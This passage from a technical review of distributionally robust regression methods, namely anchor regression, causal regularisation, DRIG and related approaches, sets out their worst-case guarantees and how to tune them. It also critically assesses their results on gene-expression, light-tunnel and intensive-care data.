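vvᵀ ≼ γM E[AAᵀ]Mᵀ.

The proof follows the one for causal regularisation, with MA as the observed shift. Future shifts can be up to √γ times as large as the typical effect of the anchors, but only in directions in which the anchors moved the system during training. The expectation averages over all the training data, so γ = 1 gives the pooled fit here rather than the fit to a shifted environment.

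In an example from the paper, A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a hidden variable H affects both X and Y:

- X = A + H + ε_X
- Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and the anchor solution is 1 + 2/(2 + γ). The table gives the anchor solution's risk when a fixed shift in X replaces A.

| γ | Coefficient | Risk, no shift | Risk, shift of 1.8 | Risk, shift of 4 |
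|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 19 |
| 1 (pooled) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| ∞ (causal) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The guarantee for γ = 5 covers shifts up to √5, or about 2.2. The γ = 5 solution still beats the causal coefficient up to a shift of about 3.5, but does worse beyond that. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that if all future interventions belong to the assumed set, the worst-case solution has a worst risk no larger than that of the causal function. It can do worse than the causal function if some interventions fall outside the set.

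Anchor regression also has an interpretation that needs no structural equations. The mean squared error among observations with the same A varies with A. If X, Y and A are jointly normal, anchor regression with γ = 3.84 minimises the 95% quantile of this error.

### Anchors and instrumental variables

As γ tends to infinity, the solution makes the prediction error unrelated to the anchors where possible, as instrumental-variable regression does with its instruments. The limit is the causal parameter if the anchors meet the conditions for instruments: they affect Y only through the predictors, they are unrelated to hidden causes of Y, and there are at least as many anchors as predictors.

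Anchor regression keeps its guarantee even when the anchor acts on the hidden variable. In the example, this could mean that H = A + ε_H and X = H + ε_X. The anchor regression coefficient then tends to 3 as γ grows, although the causal coefficient is still 1. If H later shifts by 2, the risk is 21 with the causal coefficient and 5 with the limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal coefficient does worse than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5, whatever the size of the shift in H. A causal parameter is therefore a safe predictor only if future shifts act on the predictors.

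Comparing the solutions at the two ends of the path is a check for causal effects. At γ = 0 the fit removes all variation that the anchors explain, while as γ goes to infinity it relies on that variation. If the two solutions agree, so do all the solutions in between. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the coefficients are then total causal effects, provided that there are no feedback loops, every predictor has an anchor acting on it, no effects cancel by coincidence, and some β makes the error unrelated to the anchors. In the first example the two solutions are 2 and 1, so the check fails, as it should with a hidden confounder.

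### What a two-environment label can identify

Often the only available anchor is a label that says which of two environments an observation comes from. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, work out the penalty for this case. With n₁ and n₂ observations, n in total, and mean residuals r̄₁ and r̄₂, it is

(n₁n₂/n²)(r̄₂ − r̄₁)².

A large γ therefore only makes the two mean residuals equal. This gives one linear equation in β, which cannot determine two or more coefficients.

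In the earlier chain X1 → Y → X2, X2 is the blood marker and the noise variances are 10, 10 and 1. If the second environment adds separate shifts to X1 and to the marker, each with mean 1 and variance 1, then X1 and Y rise by 1 on average and the marker by 2. The mean residuals are therefore equal across the environments whenever β1 + 2β2 = 1. Both the causal parameter (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) satisfy this equation. Anchor regression selects the solution with the smallest pooled error, which is about (0.09, 0.45) if the environments are equally large and so puts most of the weight on the marker.

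Data from k environments give k − 1 equations, so identifying the causal parameter this way requires more environments than predictors.

### DRIG: differences in variance as well as in mean

Shen and colleagues also use the differences in variance. Their method is distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), and it minimises

R_0(β) + γ Σ_e w_e(R_e(β) − R_0(β)),

where environment 0 is a reference and the weights w_e sum to one. The name comes from the limit for large γ, where the weighted average gradient of the risk must equal the gradient in the reference environment.

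In the chain with two shifts, the DRIG penalty is proportional to

(1 − β1 − β2)² + β2² + (1 − β1 − 2β2)².

The first two terms come from the variances of the shifts and the last from their means. Anchor regression penalises only the last term. The full sum is zero only at (1, 0), so DRIG recovers the causal parameter from the same two environments. If the environments differ only in their means and the reference has mean zero, the two methods coincide.

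With two environments, DRIG minimises the same function as causal regularisation, but its γ multiplies the average shift across environments, including the reference environment. With equal weights, γ = 5 therefore covers shifts with second moments up to 2.5 times the observed ones.

The guarantee rests on weaker assumptions than those of Kania and Wit. Let S_e be the second-moment matrix of the noise in all the structural equations of environment e, including the equation for Y. DRIG then minimises the worst risk over all future noise whose second-moment matrix is at most

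S_0 + γ Σ_e w_e(S_e − S_0).

The noise can differ between environments in any way, not just by an added shift. For example, it can double in size or change through a hidden variable.

In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, Y = 2X + ε_Y, and the noise terms in X and Y have variance 1 and covariance 0.5. The second environment adds a shift to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The next table is calculated from these numbers with equal weights. The strength of future shifts is their mean square relative to that of the observed shift.

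| Method | Coefficient | Risk, no shift | Risk, strength 2.5 | Risk, strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
| Pooled least squares | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal coefficient | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anchor regression protects less here because the mean accounts for only a fifth of the shift's mean square. Its γ multiplies only that fifth and leaves the variance at its training level. With one predictor, as here, a larger γ would bring its coefficient close to DRIG's. With several predictors, a larger γ does not always achieve this, because with two environments anchor regression can strengthen the protection in at most two directions, however many variables shifted.

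### Shifts that act on the outcome

As with causal regularisation, a large γ may not give the causal parameter if shifts affect Y directly. Shen and colleagues give a formula for the difference, which arises when the shifts in Y are correlated with those in the predictors, or when a shift in Y passes on to predictors that are effects of Y. If neither happens and the predictors shift in every direction, the limit as γ grows is still the causal parameter.

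Their second example illustrates the first kind. The shift in X is as before, but Y also receives a small direct shift, with a mean square of 0.06 and a mean product of 0.15 with the shift in X. This changes the limit from 2 to 2 + 0.15/1.25 = 2.12. Under a shift of the observed strength, the risk of the causal coefficient rises by 0.06 and the risk of the limit by 0.042. No coefficient keeps the risk constant, because the shift in X does not account for all of the shift in Y.

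DRIG's guarantee holds in all these cases, but it requires the reference environment to have the smallest noise, meaning that S_0 ≼ S_e for every e. One can check this condition in the data, because it is equivalent to the same ordering of the second-moment matrices of the observed variables (X, Y). It fails, for instance, if one environment shifts X1 and the other shifts X2. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker condition, which requires one set of environments to have sufficiently stronger interventions than the rest, but some ordering remains necessary.

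### Two arbitrary environments

Berarducci and colleagues drop the ordering and the causal model. They require two environments with finite second moments and an invertible Gram matrix in at least one of them.

To see what goes wrong without an ordering, take the chain with all noise variances equal to 1. Environment 1 adds a shift of variance 1 to X1, and environment 2 adds one to X2. The difference between their risks is

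R_1(β) − R_2(β) = (1 − β1 − β2)² − β2².

This difference has no minimum. At (−9, 10), for example, it is −100 because the predictor does very badly in environment 2. A large penalty on the difference would therefore favour such predictors.

The risk difference has a stationary point β*, where its gradient is zero. It solves the causal Dantzig equation G_Δβ* = Z_Δ, with differences now taken as environment 1 minus environment 2. Here β* = (1, 0). But G_Δ has eigenvalues 1.62 and −0.62, so the risk difference falls without limit along the direction with the negative eigenvalue.

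Berarducci and colleagues replace each eigenvalue by its absolute value and leave the eigenvectors alone. The resulting matrix G_Δ⁺ defines a new penalty,

(β − β*)ᵀG_Δ⁺(β − β*),

which is never negative and is zero at β*. They add λ/2 times this penalty to the average of the two risks. The solution is

β_λ = (G_+ + λG_Δ⁺)⁻¹(Z_+ + λG_Δ⁺β*).

In the example, it moves from the pooled coefficients (0.6, 0.4) at λ = 0 to about (0.93, 0.15) at λ = 10, and then towards (1, 0).

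The guarantee covers every distribution of (X, Y) whose second-moment matrix M satisfies

M ≼ ½M_+ + (λ/2)M_Δ⁺.

M_+ is the sum of the two training matrices, and M_Δ⁺ is the matrix that turns (β, −1) into the penalty. The risk of β is (β, −1)M(β, −1)ᵀ, so a larger M means a larger risk. The worst risk in the set equals the objective that β_λ minimises, and a normal distribution with mean zero and the largest allowed M attains it. The proof uses only matrix algebra, so it also applies when the true relation is non-linear or when Y causes X2 in one environment and X2 causes Y in the other. But without a model of how the data arise, it is hard to say which real changes would stay within the bound.

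The absolute values also make the solution depend on the units of measurement, unlike in causal regularisation. If we recorded the marker in units a tenth as large, the solution for λ = 10, converted back to the original units, would change from (0.93, 0.15) to (0.99, 0.23). The analyst therefore has to choose a scale, for instance by standardising the predictors.

The stationary point does not exist for some data. Two groups with coefficients (1, 2) and (1, −1) and the same predictor distribution have G_Δ = 0 but different vectors E[XY], so no β solves the equation. Berarducci and colleagues suggest adding non-linear functions of the predictors in such cases. This cannot help here, because every function of the predictors also has the same distribution in both groups. The method needs environments whose predictor distributions differ, whereas the maximin effect is still well defined for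 these two groups.

### When the limit is causal

If G_Δ is invertible, β_λ tends to β* as λ grows. Berarducci and colleagues prove that β* is the causal parameter under two conditions:

- The mean of Y given its direct causes is the same linear function of them in every environment.
- The vector E[X(Y − βᵀX)], evaluated at the causal parameter, is the same in every environment.

The proof that the limit equals this parameter uses only the second condition, the inner-product invariance behind the causal Dantzig estimator. The first condition is stricter than necessary. It generally excludes hidden variables that affect both Y and its observed causes, but the causal Dantzig estimator allows them.

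In one of their examples, the limit is far from the causal parameter. X1 causes Y with a coefficient of 1, a hidden variable raises both, and X2 equals −Y plus noise. The second environment shifts X1, X2 and Y. The causal parameter is (1, 0), but the estimated limit was (0.44, −0.92), and the exact limit for these distributions is about (0.59, −0.90). X2 gets most of the weight because, unlike X1, it carries information about the shift in Y.

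The same example shows that the guarantee may not cover every training environment. At β* the penalty is zero, so the worst risk over the guaranteed set is the average of the two training risks for every λ. If those risks differ, the larger one exceeds the average, so its environment lies outside the set for every λ. In the example, the exact limit has a risk of 1.19 in the unshifted environment and 2.33 in the shifted one, so the guaranteed bound of 1.76 is too low for the shifted environment.

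The gap does not affect the coefficients. Adding the absolute difference between the two risks at β* to the penalty as a constant would make the set contain both environments for every λ of at least 1. A constant does not change which β is best, so only the guaranteed risk would rise. In systems like Kania and Wit's, the two risks are equal at β*, so the gap does not arise.

The table compares the methods by what they need and what they cover.

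| Method | Training data | Future changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Causal regularisation | An unshifted and a shifted environment | Stronger versions of the observed shift |
| Anchor regression | Observed anchors with linear effects | Larger shifts in the directions in which the anchors act |
| DRIG | A reference environment and others with more noise | Larger changes in the means or variances of the noise |
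| Berarducci and colleagues | Any two environments whose predictors differ enough for β* to exist | Any change that keeps the second moments of (X, Y) within a bound |

### Shifts in directions never seen in training

In all four methods, a larger penalty adds protection only in directions where the training environments differed. For other directions, the training data may not determine the worst risk.

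In the earlier example, the only predictor, X, equals Y plus noise, and Y and the noise each have variance 1. If X never shifted in training, least squares would give a coefficient of 0.5 and a risk of 0.5. A later shift in X with a mean square of m would add m/4 to the risk, because X would move and Y would not. But if the variables are normal, the same data could also come from a model in which X causes Y with a coefficient of 0.5. Y would then move with X, and the shift would add nothing to the risk. Even unlimited unshifted data could not distinguish the two models, because both give it the same distribution.

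In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang compute the worst risk of each β over possible shifts, under every model that fits the training data, and keep the largest. They assume linear models in which shifts act on the predictors but not on Y or hidden variables. They also need an upper limit C on the length of the causal parameter, because otherwise the largest worst risk would be infinite.

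The training shifts identify the causal parameter only along the directions in which they moved the predictors. Call this identified part β_S. The remaining part can have any length up to C_u = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²). Let γ limit the strength of future shifts in the seen directions, whose second-moment matrix is M_seen, and let γ′ limit the mean square of shifts in the new directions. The largest worst risk is then

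R_0(β) + γ(β_S − β)ᵀM_seen(β_S − β) + γ′(C_u + ‖β_u‖)²,

where β_u is the part of β in the new directions. The first two terms are the familiar reference risk and the penalty for seen shifts. The third arises because the unknown part of the causal parameter may have its full length and point the opposite way from β_u. If γ′ is zero, this term vanishes and the worst risk is computable even though the causal parameter is not.

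In the one-predictor example with C = 1, the best coefficient is (1 − γ′)/(2 + γ′) when γ′ is below 1. It falls from 0.5 without shifts to 0.33 at γ′ = 0.25 and reaches zero at γ′ = 1. For larger shifts, it stays at zero, so the best predictor ignores X. Kostin and colleagues prove in general that once the unseen shifts are strong enough, the best predictor puts no weight on the new directions.

Even then the risk keeps growing. In the example, ignoring X gives a worst risk of 1 + γ′, because X might truly affect Y with a coefficient of 1 or −1, and a shift in X would then also move Y. At γ′ = 4 this risk is 5, compared with 9.5 for least squares. For strong unseen shifts, the best achievable risk generally grows in proportion to C_u²γ′, and the risks of anchor regression and least squares typically grow faster. If all the future shifts are in new directions, the risks of these two methods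 grow at the same rate.

Simulations with normal data agreed with the theory. When future shifts were in the same directions as those in training, the worst risks of anchor regression and the new method levelled off as the shifts grew, while the worst risk of least squares kept rising. When new directions were added, the risks of all three methods rose linearly. The new method's risk stayed close to the theoretical lower bound, while the risks of the other two were much higher.

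Kostin and colleagues also used measurements of gene activity in single cells. They chose 28 genes as outcomes and predicted each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been switched off. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had a different predictor gene switched off.

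Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when there were no unseen directions, but both did worse than least squares once there were any. The new method then did better than both, by a margin that grew with the share of unseen shifts, and its error changed little as the shifts became stronger. These results are good evidence that the ranking of methods depends on whether future shifts resemble the old ones. They are weaker evidence for the new method's guarantee, since switching off a gene is not simply an added shift in a linear system. The user must also supply C and a limit on the new shifts, and the training data cannot provide either.

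### Nonlinear relations beyond the observed range

The linear methods can extrapolate because a line fitted in one range also applies outside it. Christiansen and colleagues study when extrapolation is still possible if Y = f(X) plus noise and f may be nonlinear. In their setting, hidden variables may affect both X and Y, but the interventions do not act on Y directly.

Suppose we know only that f is continuous, and future interventions move X into a region with no training data. Then no method can guarantee a worst risk close to the best possible, even if we know f exactly on the observed range, because continuity does not limit how large or small f can be farther outside that range. For any predictor and any number c, there is a model with the same training distribution in which the predictor's worst risk exceeds the best possible one by at least c.

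A guarantee requires an assumption about f outside the data. For example, one sufficient assumption is that f is a weighted sum of known functions and that the training data determine the weights. Another option is to assume that f continues in a straight line from the edge of the observed range. NILE, a method by Christiansen and colleagues, uses an outside variable as an instrument to estimate f within that range and then extends the estimate linearly.

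A limit on the slope of f gives a partial guarantee. Suppose the slope is at most K and interventions move X at most δ outside the observed range. Two such functions that agree on the range can differ by at most 2Kδ outside it. If the interventions also remove any link between X and the hidden variables, the worst risk is within 4K²δ² of the best possible. With K = 2, this margin is 0.16 for δ = 0.1 but 16 for δ = 1, so the guarantee is useful only close to the data. If the link remains, the margin is larger and also depends on the noise in Y.

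A second impossibility result concerns outside variables such as anchors. Suppose f is linear, but the effect of A on X is only known to be continuous. If A later takes a value outside its observed range, X can shift by an unknown amount. With hidden confounding, every predictor except the causal function can then do arbitrarily badly. The guarantee of anchor regression avoids this only because the anchors are assumed to act linearly.

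Christiansen and colleagues note that a similar result holds when A is a category, such as a hospital. A hospital that was not in the training data is a new value of A, and the labels of the training hospitals don't determine how far it will shift the predictors. To protect against a new hospital, one must therefore assume a limit on the size and direction of its shift, or measure the shift once data from some of its patients are available.

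## Choosing the amount of protection, and what it cost in tests

Causal regularisation, DRIG and anchor regression all need a limit on the strength of future shifts, which cannot be determined from the training environments alone. Data from those environments can only be used to estimate the worst risk under a limit the user proposes.

### The error in the estimated worst risk

The worst-risk formula, R_0(β) + γ(R_A(β) − R_0(β)), contains the true risks in the unshifted and shifted environments. Kania and Wit replace both with sample averages and add an allowance for sampling error. If all variables are jointly normal with mean zero, the worst risk is at most

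R̂_0(β) + γ(R̂_A(β) − R̂_0(β)) + γ(1 + ‖β‖₁)²(φ_0 + φ_A),

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For an environment e with n_e observations of p predictors,

φ_e = Var(Y) · max_k Var(X_k) · (√t_e + t_e), with t_e = (4q + 8 log p)/n_e.

The user sets q, and the bound holds with a probability that Kania and Wit give as more than 1 − 2e^(−q). It covers all β at once, including coefficients fitted to the same data. (They print ‖β‖₁² + 1 instead of (1 + ‖β‖₁)², but the proof needs the larger factor. The product of variances is also large enough only if both variances are at least one.)

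The allowance shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations in the smaller environment, and grows only slowly with the number of predictors. But it is proportional to γ, because extrapolating to a stronger shift multiplies both the risk difference and its error. With 10 predictors, 1,000 observations per environment, variances of about one, ‖β‖₁ = 1 and q = 3.7, the allowance is about 1.7γ. Always predicting zero has a risk of only about 1, so the bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee at this sample size. But in simulations with 1,000 data sets per sample size, the average error for the causal parameter did shrink at the rate the bound predicts.

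### Why estimates become noisy towards the causal end

As λ rises, the coefficients depend more on differences between the two environments. The path ends at the causal Dantzig estimator, Ĝ_Δ⁻¹Ẑ_Δ, which uses only these differences. Subtraction cancels whatever the environments share, but not their sampling errors.

In the earlier example with one predictor, X = Y + ε_X + A, where Y and ε_X have variance 1 and the shift A has variance 2, suppose the variables are normal and each environment has n observations. The pooled coefficient then has a standard deviation of about 0.35/√n. The standard deviation of the causal Dantzig estimator is four times as large, at 1.41/√n.

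A weaker shift makes the causal Dantzig estimator much less stable. If A has a variance of 0.2 and each environment has 100 observations, the pooled coefficient is about as precise as before, but the causal Dantzig estimator divides by a number with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.42. This denominator is negative in about a third of samples and often close to zero, so the estimate is sometimes enormous. Kania and Wit report medians instead of means in their simulations for this reason.

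### Cross-validation on the risk difference

Kania and Wit choose λ by cross-validation, but with an unusual criterion:

1. Divide the observations of both environments into folds.
2. For each candidate λ, fit the model to all folds but one.
3. On the remaining fold, compute the absolute risk difference |R̂_A − R̂_0|.
4. Average over the folds and pick the λ with the smallest average.

The reasoning is that when γ is very large, the worst risk is roughly γ times the risk difference. For normal data, the selected model's true risk difference provably approaches the smallest risk difference achieved by any candidate λ.

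This criterion suits someone who is worried about arbitrarily strong shifts. It has no term for average error, and with unlimited data the risk difference never rises with λ, so the criterion can select the largest λ available. Kania and Wit say that cross-validation converges to the causal Dantzig estimator in large samples. Berarducci and colleagues use the same idea with their own penalty as the criterion, and in two of their simulations it selected λ = 30, the largest value available.

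In the one-predictor example with a shift variance of 2, the path ends at β = 0. Choosing this much protection gives 50% more error than pooled least squares if future data resemble the training data.

In small samples, cross-validation often selects a moderate λ because smaller residuals make the estimated risk difference less noisy there than at β = 0, not because the method balances accuracy against protection. Suppose each fold in the example has 50 observations per environment. At β = 0 the true risk difference is zero, but the absolute value of its estimate averages 0.23. At the pooled coefficient the true difference is 0.22 and the average is 0.24. The average is lowest, at about 0.17, when λ is around 2.5. With 500 observations per environment in each fold, it is lowest when λ is between 6 and 7. (These figures ignore the error in the fitted coefficients.) The selected λ therefore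 depends on the amount of data, although the strength of future shifts does not.

### Choosing γ from other information

The most direct alternative is to choose γ from subject knowledge, such as how inaccurate a laboratory's future test kits could be. Shen and colleagues say the user must do this when there are no data from the target environment.

An ordinary penalty on the coefficients complicates the choice of γ. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) added lasso and ridge penalties to anchor regression. When they made the ordinary penalty ten times as strong, the best γ fell to about a tenth of its previous value, and they know of no explanation. Someone who sets γ from knowledge of the shifts and then adds an ordinary penalty could therefore be far from the best value.

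With several environments, one can leave out each in turn, fit the model to the rest and choose the γ with the lowest average error on the environments left out. This measures prediction error in a new environment, which is usually what the user cares about. It works if the future environment differs from the training environments about as much as they differ from each other. In the hospital data of Londschien and colleagues, it typically selected a γ between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for hospitals like those in training but too small for three very different ones. Choosing the γ with the lowest worst error would not fix this, because the hospitals differ in noise and the noisiest could determine the choice. Causal regularisation with only one unshifted and one shifted environment cannot leave either out, because it needs both.

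Data from the target can also help, even without outcomes. Shen and colleagues propose a version of DRIG, called DRIG-A, that chooses weights w_e ≥ 0 to bring

G_0 + Σ_e w_e(G_e − G_0)

as close as possible to the target's Gram matrix. The sum of the weights is then γ. In the one-predictor example, G_0 = 2 and G_A = 4. If X has a variance of 22 in the target, solving 2 + 2γ = 22 gives γ = 10, which is right if a stronger shift in X caused the increase. But X would also have a variance of 22 if the variance of Y had risen from 1 to 21. The best coefficient would then be 0.95, whereas γ = 10 gives 0.05. A few target outcomes can reveal the difference, and DRIG-A uses them if they are available.

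### An interval for the risk difference

Once the user has settled on a λ, it helps to know how precisely the data determine the risk difference, the slope of the worst risk in γ. Kania and Wit give a bootstrap confidence interval for it, using data that played no part in choosing λ. They draw many resamples from each environment, refit the model with the same λ and record the risk difference each time. If Δ is the estimate from the full sample and Δ_α is the α-quantile of the resampled values, the 95% interval runs from

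2Δ − Δ_0.975 to 2Δ − Δ_0.025,

with any negative part cut off.

In a simulation with 500 data sets and 1,000 resamples for each, the bootstrap intervals had close to 95% coverage even in small samples. However, all these models used λ = 0.3 (γ = 0.65), which is close to pooled least squares. Near the causal end, the true risk difference approaches zero, its lowest possible value, and bootstrap intervals are often unreliable at such a boundary. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about coverage for strongly protected models.

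### Simulations, a fish market and yeast

Kania and Wit simulated training environments with 250 or 1,000 observations each. The test shifts had 10, 100 or 1,000 times the variance of the training shift, which made them about 3, 10 or 32 times as large. Some models along the causal regularisation path had a much lower median risk than the causal Dantzig estimator, which is supposed to be best for extreme shifts. In a second simulation, they varied the strength of the training shift and chose λ by cross-validation. Causal regularisation again had the lower median test risk in every setting. Cross-validation can therefore be useful in small samples, even for someone who expects very strong shifts, because it avoids the noisiest estimates.

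The first real-data example uses daily sales at the Fulton fish market in New York. The task is to predict log quantity sold from log average price. The training data come from Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays, split into fair-weather and stormy environments, and the test data come from Wednesdays. Prices differed between stormy and fair days. In each of 1,000 resamples of the Wednesdays, causal regularisation had a lower risk than the causal Dantzig estimator.

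The second example uses measurements of gene activity in yeast, with 262 observations of unmodified yeast and 1,479 of yeast with one gene deleted, a different gene each time. The outcome is the activity of one gene that nobody deleted, and the predictors are ten of the deleted genes. Kania and Wit chose the genes whose mean activity differed most between the two environments. They divided the 1,479 observations into 25 folds, trained on 24 and tested on the remaining one. Causal regularisation had the lower risk in all 25 tests.

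Neither example shows that protection is better than pooling, because Kania and Wit compared their method only with the causal Dantzig estimator and not with pooled least squares. The missing comparison matters because the test shift wasn't clearly stronger than the training shift in either example. Wednesdays can have fair or stormy weather like any other day. The held-out yeast observations are a random part of the shifted environment, and for such data the recommended choice in theory is λ = 1, an ordinary least squares fit to the shifted environment. A method that moves away from the causal Dantzig estimator should do well on such tests, but pooled least squares might have done just as well. The 1,000 resamples also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would, because they all come from the same Wednesdays.

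### Single-cell data

Berarducci and colleagues compared their method with pooled least squares on measurements of gene activity in single human retinal cells, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. The training data had two environments, one with 11,485 unperturbed cells and one with 1,120 cells in which the experimenters had intervened on one of four predictor genes. The test data came from 417 other interventions.

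| Training cells | λ from cross-validation | Interventions where pooled least squares had the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| All (11,485 and 1,120) | 1.93 | 75.3% |
| 100 per environment | 0.28 | 22.8% |

Berarducci and colleagues suggest that with all the cells, the penalty adds variability for little benefit, because pooled least squares is already precise and many of the test interventions resemble the training data. With 100 cells per environment, they think pooled least squares is less precise, and a moderate penalty improves it by using the differences between the environments.

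Their counts show that similarity to the training data explains at most part of the first result. By their approximate classification, 121 test interventions were within the range for which pooled least squares is the worst-case solution, another 77 were within the larger range that λ = 1.93 covers, and 219 were outside both. Pooled least squares won in about 314 cases. Even if it won in all 198 cases within the two ranges, it also won in at least 116 (53%) of the 219 outside them. These interventions probably changed the cells in directions that the penalty does not protect against.

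The second explanation is also incomplete. Berarducci and colleagues note that a larger λ usually makes the coefficients more variable, so sampling error alone is no reason to prefer the penalised fit. The two analyses also differ in λ, not just in sample size. In the one-predictor example, a model with λ = 0.28 beats pooled least squares once the mean square of the test shift reaches 0.57 times that of the observed shift, compared with 0.87 times for λ = 1.93. The milder penalty would therefore beat pooled least squares more often even with the same training data. Fitting the full sample with λ = 0.28 would separate the effect of λ from that of sample size.

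Chance may also matter, because all 417 comparisons in the second row appear to rest on one draw of 100 cells per environment, and so on a single pair of fitted models. If that draw happened to put pooled least squares at a disadvantage, the method would have done badly on most interventions at once. Repeating the analysis with many draws would show how often this happens.

The number of wins also doesn't measure their size. With all the cells, most differences in error were small. Pooled least squares was slightly better in many cases, and the penalised model was much better in a few. With 100 cells per environment, the penalised model again avoided some of the largest errors. One would expect this pattern from a method that gives up a little accuracy in ordinary conditions to limit the error in bad ones. Berarducci and colleagues show the distribution of the differences but give no average,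 so it is unclear whether the small losses outweigh the large gains.

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on the same kind of cells and got a more favourable result. They trained on the unperturbed cells and ten environments, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes, including the outcome gene. They tested on 50 interventions, chosen from hundreds on other genes because least squares fitted to the unperturbed cells had the largest errors on them. DRIG's largest error across these 50 fell as γ increased and levelled off at a γ of about 5. Its typical errors fell as well. Anchor regression's errors followed the same pattern but were generally larger. The fit that minimised the largest training risk did worse than both.

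The two studies do not contradict each other, because Shen and colleagues looked only at cases where an unprotected model had failed. Any reasonable alternative has an advantage in those cases, so their test shows a gain in hard conditions but does not measure the loss in ordinary ones. The comparison between DRIG and anchor regression is fairer, since neither was used to select the cases. It suggests that the interventions changed the variances of the genes as well as their means, and anchor regression with environment labels cannot use the changes in variance.

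Shen and colleagues also pooled the 50 interventions into a single target and gave the two adaptive versions of DRIG a few of the target's outcomes. Both then predicted better than every method that used only the training environments. DRIG-A+, the more flexible version, also beat least squares fitted to the target data alone, but its advantage shrank as the number of known outcomes grew.

### The light tunnel

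Gene data cannot show whether a method finds the true causes, because nobody knows them with certainty. Berarducci and colleagues therefore also used a light tunnel, a physical device with lamps, sensors and polarising filters whose causal structure is known. The outcome was the infrared light at one sensor. It has five direct causes: the red, green and blue settings of the main lamp and two small lights near the sensor. Twelve other predictors were not causes.

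The data contain 53 environments of 1,000 observations each, which make 1,378 pairs. For each pair, flexible curves were fitted for all 17 predictors, and each predictor was tested at the 5% level to see whether it contributed. Cross-validation selected λ = 0 for 521 pairs, where the two methods are identical. The table gives averages over the other 857 pairs.

| Measure | Pooled least squares | Causal regularisation |
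|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of causes found) | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Specificity (share of non-causes left out) | 0.641 | 0.681 |
| Precision (share of selected predictors that are causes) | 0.440 | 0.475 |

Causal regularisation left out an average of 8.2 of the 12 non-causes per pair, compared with 7.7, and found almost as many causes. Over all 1,378 pairs, the gain in specificity shrinks from 0.040 to about 0.025. Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹² for the difference in specificity and 0.095 for sensitivity. But each environment appears in up to 52 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value for specificity suggests.

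The experiment was also a poor setting for showing what the method can do. As Berarducci and colleagues point out, none of the predictors is an effect of the infrared reading, so pooled least squares had nothing like the blood marker to bias it. With the right curves, pooled least squares would leave out about 95% of the non-causes at this test level. Both methods left out fewer than 70%, which suggests that the fitted curves were wrong in ways that neither method corrects. A larger standard error could also explain part of the gain, because it makes every predictor less likely to pass the test.

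### Intensive care

Hospital data are closer to the intended use of most of these methods. Shen and colleagues predicted the average heart rate of intensive-care patients on their third day from 31 variables. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 patients from a Boston hospital. DRIG with a suitable γ had a lower error than pooled least squares, while anchor regression and minimising the largest training risk brought no improvement. No region met the condition for a reference environment, so DRIG did well outside the setting of its main guarantee. However, 67 patients from one hospital are too few to rank the methods.

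Londschien and colleagues ran a far larger test, with 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. They used each of six databases in turn as the test set for models trained on the other five. They used the remaining three, including one from a children's hospital in China, only for testing because their patients or measurements were very different. The tasks included predicting creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead.

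Besides linear anchor regression, they used boosted trees, which add many small decision trees one after another. They chose the values in each tree's leaves to minimise the anchor regression objective, with the database as the anchor. The trees have no known guarantee at a finite γ, but they have a practical advantage over linear models because their predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data instead of growing without limit.

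For creatinine, a γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error of the boosted trees by about 1% on four of the nine databases and by about 3% on the children's hospital. The linear model's error fell by 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. Results for the other tasks were similar but not always positive. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they come from curves over many values of γ, and choosing γ by leaving out one environment at a time gave values that were too small for the most unusual hospitals. In the same procedure, the average error across the six main databases was typically lowest at a γ between 1 and 4, and more protection made average predictions worse.

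To judge whether a 1% gain is useful, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients from the target hospital would be needed to train an equally good local model. On several databases, the best γ about doubled this number, so a small percentage gain was equivalent to a lot of local data. At the children's hospital, where the percentage gain was largest, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the protected model.

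The benefit also did not depend on choosing a valid anchor. Models predicting lactate, a blood measure that rises when tissues lack oxygen, still improved on some databases when diagnosis codes served as anchors. Hospitals assign these codes at the end of a stay, so they can depend on the predictors and the outcome, which violates the theory's assumptions. Londschien and colleagues take this result as a sign that the method is robust. The result also means that a gain on new hospitals is not good evidence that the causal model behind the method is correct.

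A hospital with some outcome data of its own can do better by refitting the external model. Londschien and colleagues refitted the boosted trees by keeping their structure and moving the values in their leaves towards the local data. For the linear model, they shrank the local coefficients towards those from the other hospitals. The unadjusted external model was best when there were very few local patients, but refitting did better when there were more. For five of the six main databases, the external data stopped being useful once a hospital had between 10,000 and 50,000 patients of its own.
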